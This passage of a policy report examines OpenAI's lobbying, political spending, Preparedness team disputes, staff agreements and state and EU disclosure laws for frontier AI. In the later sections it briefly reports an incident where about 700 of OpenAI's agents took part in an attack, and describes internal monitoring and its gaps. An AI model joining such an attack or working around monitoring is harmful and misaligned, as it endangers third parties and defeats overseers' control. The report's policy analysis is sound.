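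By spring 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor the override that technology companies had sought for almost a year. Lehane turned to "reverse federalism", his strategy of getting states to pass matching laws. He told Politico that the states involved were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. He modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely regarded as gifts to the industry because people could not sue over violations. But Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to reassure a worried public.

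In July Lehane listed three elements he thought state laws needed: incident reports, independent audits, and published safety frameworks with risk assessments. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Matching state laws would thus set a maximum as well as a minimum for what companies must do, at least until Congress acted.

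Lehane took a different tone in September, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and said that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". In it, he endorsed four California bills on AI assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane said it had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Infobae's *Algo más que compromisos voluntarios* (2026) described the article as a change from OpenAI's earlier opposition to state rules, though the company had already endorsed the Illinois bill in May.

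The September endorsements came late, after all four bills had passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them on the day Lehane's article appeared, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). One of those two, SB 813, sets up a way to designate qualified assessors but does not by itself require any developer to hire one. The day before the article appeared, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders responded by calling for regulation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). OpenAI had been discussing the same concerns for weeks and probably prepared its article before the resignation, but the resignation made the timing favorable for requesting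 rules.

Lehane went further in his plans for November, promising "speed limits" for AI, meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that his team had been saving proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged", to release right after the midterm elections. In a memo for 2028 presidential candidates, Lehane recommended a "third path" between people who want no speed limits and people who would leave control of AI to "a self-appointed elite", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. He cited his own polling, in which 53% of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24% wanted a pause.

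According to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026), the memo proposed enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. If the last of these means that officials could order a shutdown, OpenAI has changed its position since June. But it could also mean that developers must be able to shut down their own models, which was one of the requirements in SB 1047.

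On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models crossed an agreed threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether the developer could reliably monitor its models. They wrote that no superintelligence would be better than humans losing control of the future to it, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

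InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between companies.

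One reading of this history is that OpenAI changed its view as the evidence changed. The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities gave it new reasons for caution, and it paused training, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. It supported mandatory audits in Illinois months before the September rush, and later in Massachusetts. Even Calvin thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". Zvi, a commentator who often criticises AI companies for doing too little about safety, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the June plan "exceeds expectations a lot".

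The other reading is that OpenAI supports the weakest rules it can realistically get. It opposed SB 1047 when a veto was possible, and came to support SB 53 and the RAISE Act after helping to shape them. Its federal plan would leave launch decisions with developers and prevent states from requiring more on frontier safety. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards, given its record on SB 1047.

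Neither explanation fits the whole record. Growing capabilities can explain why a company moved from supporting light rules to supporting strict ones, but not why OpenAI asked for licences in 2023 and then fought a milder bill in 2024, when its models were more capable. A preference for weak rules doesn't explain why it accepted audits in Illinois when it could have asked the state to copy New York's law. Most likely, OpenAI has become more willing to be inspected but is still unwilling to let a regulator decide whether it can release a model. Its response to a federal bill that has a real chance of passing and would let a regulator block releases would be better evidence of its position than another essay.

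### Political money

Companies and their executives can also influence policy by helping to elect the people who make it. In the United States, an ordinary political action committee (PAC) collects limited donations, often from a company's employees, and can give money to candidates. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

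The best-known AI super PAC is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 to oppose a patchwork of state AI rules. It says its network raised $125 million that year. Its largest donors include Brockman and his wife Anna, who have given $25 million between them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network has one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. It also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, that can run ads on political issues without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

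The network's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary by just over 4,000 votes. Some advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, although one of Palantir's founders had donated to the super PAC. Bores said he had left the company because of its immigration enforcement work. He told Lapowsky that the group had announced its campaign against him so early to scare other legislators away from regulating AI.

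The strategy worked less well later in the year. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The two largest AI super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

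OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and has no employee PAC. The company describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and says it neither directs the group nor has visibility into its operations.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI has given to one. The claim about visibility is harder to check and less convincing. Lehane helped create the group and informally advises it, according to reports Lapowsky cites. OpenAI says employees may advise political organisations in a personal capacity, so its statement may be literally accurate. But it is hard to see how the head of a company's policy team could keep his private advice on AI politics separate from his job.

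Brockman's money should not strictly count as evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the company did not spend it. It is still relevant because he helps set the company's public position and signed its November call for limits on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's work in the states with the super PAC's campaign to override state laws. But OpenAI's own plan also ends in overriding state laws, so the two efforts differ mainly in what Congress would have to pass first.

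OpenAI has spent money on a ballot measure, a proposed law that voters decide on directly. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California measure on AI and child safety. OpenAI then introduced a competing, less extensive one, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two later agreed on a joint measure. OpenAI says that it acted because protecting children was urgent and that the joint measure was what it had set out to achieve. Critics saw the competing measure as a way to threaten both sides with an expensive and confusing campaign.

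In February 2026 Anthropic announced a donation of $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It has also set up an employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC. This spending matches Anthropic's stated priorities more closely than Brockman's spending matches OpenAI's, but it also helps elect politicians who may regulate Anthropic's competitors.

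Meta has set up super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which works on state elections, and another for California. Politico reported in May 2026 that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent a combined $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Targeting state races makes sense for a company worried about state laws, because a few million dollars has much more effect there than in a race for Congress.

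### The subpoenas to non-profits

In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Several non-profits objected, including Encode, which filed a brief opposing the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. OpenAI responded to the objections by sending leaders of several of the groups subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents.

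A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home. In it, OpenAI asked for his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, which Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate people campaigning for a law that would bind it. He denied that Musk was funding Encode, though the group had received money from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had donated.

Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI told Lapowsky that its lawyers, not Lehane, were in charge of them. That explanation is plausible for part of the request, since Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit and OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding out whether a competitor was behind its critics. It is harder to see why a dispute about corporate structure required documents about a state safety bill. Only insiders could confirm whether anyone at OpenAI meant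 to frighten its critics. Whatever the intent, the subpoenas were a heavy burden for a small organisation, and Calvin called the experience the most stressful period of his professional life.

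## Why the work is harder to see than that of non-profits

In August 2026, outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company had disbanded it, though both said that senior staff in separate subject areas were now responsible for its work. A similar dispute about GovAI would be unlikely, because it publishes a staff list.

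Besides whether a team exists, an outsider might want to know who is on it, what it works on, what it advised, and whether anyone followed the advice. Ivanov's 2023 list had little detail on what company teams worked on, and a team's advice is usually harder to see than the topics it works on.

| Part | Frontier AI company | Non-profit such as GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the team | Usually only leaders, registered lobbyists and authors of papers | Usually most or all of the staff |
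| What it works on | Partly, from job advertisements, safety frameworks and papers | Mostly, from publications |
| What it advised | Rarely, apart from public comments on proposed laws | Often, because the publication is the advice; private briefings stay private |
| Whether anyone followed the advice | Very rarely | Sometimes, if a government later acts, though its reasons may be unclear |

### How far outsiders could get in the Preparedness dispute

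OpenAI gave the same two-sentence denial to several outlets, including TNW, Engadget and ETV Bharat. ETV Bharat printed it beside the original claims in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). TNW put it above an unchanged article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget, in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for inaccurate information and added, without giving a source, that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. None of this is independent confirmation, because all three outlets relied on one newspaper report and one company statement.

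Other evidence is weaker than it looks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident database with an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The entry records the disbanding as fact, but its summary is AI-generated, and it is dated two days before OpenAI's denial. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes the Preparedness team as active, but it has no date, and companies often leave old text in advertisements.

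In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams already shared the company's preparedness work. Yet OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic a few weeks later. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also listed a preparedness team when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said about 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had therefore kept using the team's name for over a year after saying that several teams did its work. An employee could have seen the loss of the team's head as the end of the team, while a spokesperson honestly said that it still existed.

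A remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, counts against Engadget's statement that only the head had changed. He defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which retells the Financial Times report. That sounds like a bigger change than a new head. But he may have been talking about a wider reorganisation in July, which put all the safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese.

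Outsiders could therefore be fairly sure of the arrangement that neither side disputed, and they had reasonable evidence that Scandinaro had left his post. They could not tell whether the leaders for each subject still met as a team, shared a budget, or had a manager between them and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Most likely, OpenAI kept most of the people and either removed the post that coordinated their work or left it empty. Two staff lists showing each person's manager, one from June and one from September, would probably settle the question.

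Advice is harder to trace than staffing, even for members of Congress. Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI, in replying to his questions about the Hugging Face incident, had not explained who classified the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, at what level, or when. A week later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for any recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee that the company had rejected or not carried out. OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly.

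The best evidence on this point is testimony that Kolter, who chairs the board committee, gave in a lawsuit brought by a competitor. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for non-profit control of OpenAI, quoted the testimony in a September report and pointed out that the public still does not know when or why the committee used these powers. Outsiders therefore know that the committee gave advice on at least two models, and they have its chair's word that the company accepted it.

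### Reasons for secrecy

Some of the work stays private because governance staff often write for executives and directors, and a briefing has served its purpose once they have read it. A company has no more reason to publish such a briefing than a ministry has to publish its advice to a minister.

People inside OpenAI have also had trouble seeing the work. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. In the Musk trial, former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. If even directors doubted that they were informed, the work being meant for insiders can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI's framework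 describes the Safety Advisory Group's duties at length without naming its members.

#### Security, law and the share offering

Security is a better reason to withhold some details, since a description of a safeguard's weak points would help an attacker. Publishing test methods can also show competitors how a company builds its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

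What OpenAI does publish weakens this explanation. On 18 August, the day its denial appeared, the company released *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The post says that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output, that the company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. It also acknowledges that monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. An attacker would learn more from these details than from the name of the person in charge of biological risks, but the post does not say who leads the preparedness work.

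Lawyers also have reasons to be cautious about disclosure. In the United States, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice, but the company can lose that protection by sharing them. A written warning from safety staff could also be used against the company if it launches the model and someone gets hurt. Outsiders can rarely tell how much these concerns matter, since companies seldom discuss their legal advice. But privilege doesn't protect facts such as who is on staff or when a decision was made, and a record of careful decisions can help a company defend itself.

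Competition law is a weaker explanation, because it restricts coordination between competitors and gives a company little reason to hide who works for it. Companies do risk an antitrust case if they tell each other about unreleased products or agree to delay them, and OpenAI has lobbied for protection when competitors share safety information. But companies have still found ways to share some sensitive material. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

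A company preparing to sell shares to the public has another reason to be careful. US securities law limits statements that could promote the shares before investors have a prospectus, so lawyers may want to check even a blog post about staffing. OpenAI has been preparing for an offering that could come in 2027. But the rules allow ordinary factual announcements, and the secrecy began before these preparations. OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement, according to *Obsolete*. An offering also eventually makes a company disclose more, as Anthropic did in its prospectus about the control of its board.

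#### Message control and reorganisation

OpenAI has been much more forthcoming about people joining its safety teams than about people leaving them. Sam Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment himself and called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. An unsourced sentence in Engadget's correction revealed that Scandinaro was no longer in the post. His predecessor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn. Platformer revealed the end of the Mission Alignment team.

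This pattern suggests that OpenAI manages what people hear about its safety staff. The main reason to doubt this is that almost all companies like to announce a good hire, but few announce that a manager has changed jobs. OpenAI has also published news that hurt it, including its finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Even so, a wish to control the message fits the evidence on names and roles better than security or legal concerns do. Companies have similar control over what their experts say, because they review research before publication.

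Frequent reorganisation makes the work even harder to see. OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads between 2023 and 2026, and no head for most of the year before the third. In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. By August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without "interim". The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Outsiders know about the memo because Wired obtained it.

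Reorganisation explains why public information goes out of date, but not why the company leaves it uncorrected, since a web page listing teams and their leaders would take an hour to update. The company may sometimes have no settled answer about what its current teams are. If staff had moved to new managers while their old team kept its name, even a well-informed employee might be unsure whether the team still existed.

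#### Staff agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Acknowledging that the agreement existed also breached it. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

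Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision but should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that within days the company told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticising it. The exception was agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's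 agreements. It is not publicly known whether the regulator took any direct action.

The secrecy clause made the agreement more harmful to outsiders' understanding than a ban on criticism alone would have been. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted in the weeks after the story broke, pointed out that because the agreement covered its own existence, it was hard to be confident that any particular person was free to speak. A former employee who said nothing might have been content, bound by the agreement, or uninterested. For years, then, the lack of public complaints from OpenAI's former staff was almost useless as evidence that they had none.

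These terms can't explain much of the silence at OpenAI today. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, left in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, so a former employee can usually say that a company's culture is bad but can't publish the memo that shows it. Other companies have kept stricter terms. Meta has held a former employee to a non-disparagement agreement, arguing that she signed it voluntarily, according to Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

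### Why non-profits publish, and what they have to file

A policy non-profit usually has no product to sell. It influences decisions by getting officials and journalists to read its work and trust the people who wrote it, so it has good reason to put their names on the cover. Funders also want to see what a grant paid for, and a published paper is easy to show them. US private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, so an outsider can often find a non-profit's income by looking up the foundations that support it.

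Most US non-profits with annual receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000 also have to file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year, and the public can read it. (Private foundations file a different version.) The table compares the form's main items with what a US company has to make public. New laws on frontier AI add some duties for companies, but these mostly concern models and incidents.

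| Form 990 item | Non-profit | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Describes its three largest programmes, with spending on each | Nothing | Describes its business and main risks |
| Leaders | Names all directors and officers, with their pay | Usually names directors and executives when it reports a private share sale; no pay | Names directors and executives, with pay for directors and usually five executives |
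| Other staff | Gives the number of employees; names certain highly paid ones | Nothing | Gives the number of employees |
| Contractors | Names the five best paid above $100,000 | Nothing | Nothing in general |
| Spending | Breaks it down by type and purpose | Nothing | Publishes audited accounts, including total research spending |
| Lobbying | Reports its spending | Federal lobbying reports, if it meets the thresholds | The same |
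| Grants to US organisations | Names recipients of more than $5,000 | Nothing | Nothing in general |
| Sources of money | Reports large donations, but can usually hide donors' names from the public | Reports the amount raised in a private sale, but not the investors | Names holders of more than 5% of its voting shares |
| Deals with insiders | Reports loans, grants and certain other transactions | Nothing | Reports those above $120,000 |

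Private companies such as OpenAI have to disclose very little. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are listed, and they publish accounts sooner and in more detail than a non-profit's Form 990, which can be filed more than ten months after the financial year ends. But these companies are so large that a governance team's spending can't be identified within the totals. A listed company must promptly report when its chief executive or finance chief leaves, but not when it replaces a head of preparedness.

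Form 990 has a similar weakness. It lists only officers, directors and certain senior or highly paid staff, so it leaves out most of a non-profit's researchers, and it doesn't include any of their advice. If OpenAI had to file the same form for its commercial business, the best-paid employees on it would probably be technical researchers. Readers can learn far more about GovAI's work from its staff list and papers than from a Form 990, and GovAI publishes them mainly because it wants people to read them.

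The OpenAI Foundation does file Form 990, but the form covers the foundation's own directors and staff, not the governance teams, which work for the commercial company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time. Future forms could help show whether it does, since they might list a well-paid oversight chief, though perhaps a year or more after that person started work.

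### Where the contrast fails

Non-profits look less open in their dealings with governments. Researchers who brief officials in private seldom publish what was said, and much of this advice falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. A company's lobbying report gives little detail, but it lists the lobbyists and the bills. An outsider may therefore know more about Anthropic's contacts with Congress than about those of a think tank that advises the same committee.

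Funding is another exception, because politically active non-profits such as Build American AI can keep their donors' names private. Readers may know who wrote such a group's policy paper but not who paid for it, whereas they know that the company pays for a Google DeepMind paper.

Companies also publish technical material that no non-profit could produce. After the Hugging Face incident, outsiders learned that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to material that Not For Private Gain cites, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the tests continued. This is a rare public case of both internal advice and its result, although it does not identify who gave the advice or which manager accepted it.

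The difference in visibility is greatest for names and roles, and for advice about a company's own models. But part of the difference comes from comparing unlike things, because GovAI's papers are its finished product, while a risk assessment is a step in making someone else's product. A fairer comparison would be with a non-profit's internal decisions, such as why it dropped a project or softened a conclusion before publication. Outsiders rarely see those either, though they have less need to, because a bad decision of that kind does not lead to the release of a dangerous model.

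## What the law makes the companies disclose

Until recently, most public information about risk governance came from documents that companies chose to publish, but the law now requires some disclosure. A frontier AI company may have to disclose information to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to investors, and information given to one audience may never reach the others. California, for example, requires large developers to give state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but exempts those summaries from public records requests.

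### Who the rules cover

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the disclosure duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so Google DeepMind meets it through Alphabet.

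New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. It was the third state law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

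The safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice is for providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

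The European Commission also lists Amazon among the Code's signatories, but not DeepSeek. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Rules | Main duties apply from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
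| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

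All three state laws also let the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If a developer commits in its framework to having a committee review every launch, skipping a review is a violation. Promises that used to be voluntary are now legally enforceable, which gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company is covered, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used and private companies don't have to publish their revenue. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which should identify the covered companies that comply.

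### What they must publish about governance

California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers ten subjects. One is how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Another is how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

Neither clause requires names, job titles or a statement of who can stop a launch. A company could probably meet the governance clause with a paragraph about a review committee and regular compliance checks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Appointing someone new to an existing post, such as head of preparedness, would probably not count as a material change, so the company would not have to publish anything.

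The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers nearly the same list of subjects but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Officials could use that wording to reject a vague description, though nobody can test this until the law takes effect. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could ask companies for more information about roles without passing another law.

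Illinois uses California's governance clause and adds an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. This is the most promising clause in the American laws for finding out who holds decision rights, because the auditor has to examine what authority a safety officer has in practice as well as whether the company has designated one.

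The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions. It must start hiring auditors in 2028, so the first reports are at least a year away. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

The EU Code is far more specific about roles. A signatory's framework must contain "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides that responsibility into four parts:

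- Oversight means supervising the whole process, typically through a board committee.
- Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to executives who run activities that create the risks, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive should be in charge of this, and that executive must not also run research or product development.
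- Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the process is adequate. A head of internal audit could do this.

A signatory that follows this pattern, as appropriate to its risks, can presume it has met the measure, but it may organise the work differently. The most important part of the pattern is the separation between the executive who assesses the risk and the people who build the product. The American laws have no such rule. Under the Code, boards should also oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

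Signatories don't have to publish most of this detail. They must publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Europe therefore asks companies for a better account of who is responsible than California does, but gives the public less right to read it.

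The state laws let a company make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The laws don't require a company to name a committee chair, so it can leave the name out, even though redacting it would be hard to justify on any of these grounds.

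### What regulators receive in confidence

Regulators are entitled to some information that the public isn't. In all three states, large developers must send regulators summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover models that no outsider knows about. All three states exempt both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from public records laws.

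The public will instead receive annual reports with anonymised incident totals. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Few companies meet the thresholds, so readers may be able to guess which company had an unusual incident, but they won't be able to confirm it from the reports.

New York and Illinois will also collect information about ownership. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. It must also name three contacts for questions from officials. The states can't include the contact details in their published lists of developers, and the laws don't require them to publish the owners' names. A developer that operates a frontier model in either state without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

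Signatories to the EU's code of practice have to disclose the most. By the time a model goes on the market, the Commission's AI Office should have access to a full Model Report explaining the risks and why the company considers them acceptable. Companies may redact the report only on national security law grounds. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. Companies generally have to send an update at least every six months for their most capable models.

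Signatories must also keep a record of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could use that record to find out what outsiders can't, such as whether a safety adviser objected to a launch and why the company went ahead. But the Code doesn't require companies to record the name of each person who objected.

Illinois's officials will be in a weaker position than the AI Office. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. If the developer removes the auditor's criticism of a particular executive, the state may never see it.

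### What OpenAI published

OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It serves both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. European officials may therefore have a longer version than the public does.

The framework covers attacks on computer systems, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control of a model. Its section on responsibility for risk management is less than a page long. OpenAI says there that it maintains "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", which repeats the legal duty more than it explains how the company meets it. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

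The new information about roles mostly concerns which legal entity is responsible for compliance. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code. Regulators can use this to identify which entity to contact and perhaps to fine.

The people who can propose updates to the document include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and executive leadership. Material changes go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight". That wording doesn't clearly give either body the power to reject a change.

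The framework also lists the head of preparedness among those who can propose updates. Some accounts of the summer's reorganisation suggest OpenAI may have since abolished that post. If it did, a future version of the framework should drop the title, which would give outsiders a dated company document instead of conflicting press accounts. If the post is only vacant, the framework needn't change.

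OpenAI described its most important internal roles in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, before the law required it to. Other companies did the same. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the EU measures. The versions it lists for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all date from before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It lists no frameworks for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

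Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful comparison because it assigns decisions to particular roles. The table compares that policy and OpenAI's legal framework with the four responsibilities in the EU Code. Neither document uses these four categories, so the matches are approximate.

| Responsibility | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
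|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, for EU purposes | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Ownership | No post identified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Internal experts assess the risks and other staff review their work |
| Assurance | Legal and compliance reviews, with no post identified | An outside firm checks the main procedures about once a year |

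On this evidence, the document Anthropic wrote voluntarily contains more information about decision rights than the one the law required of OpenAI. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its voluntary framework fills some of the gaps. But it supports the view that these laws have so far done more to make existing descriptions binding than to produce new ones.

### What investors learn

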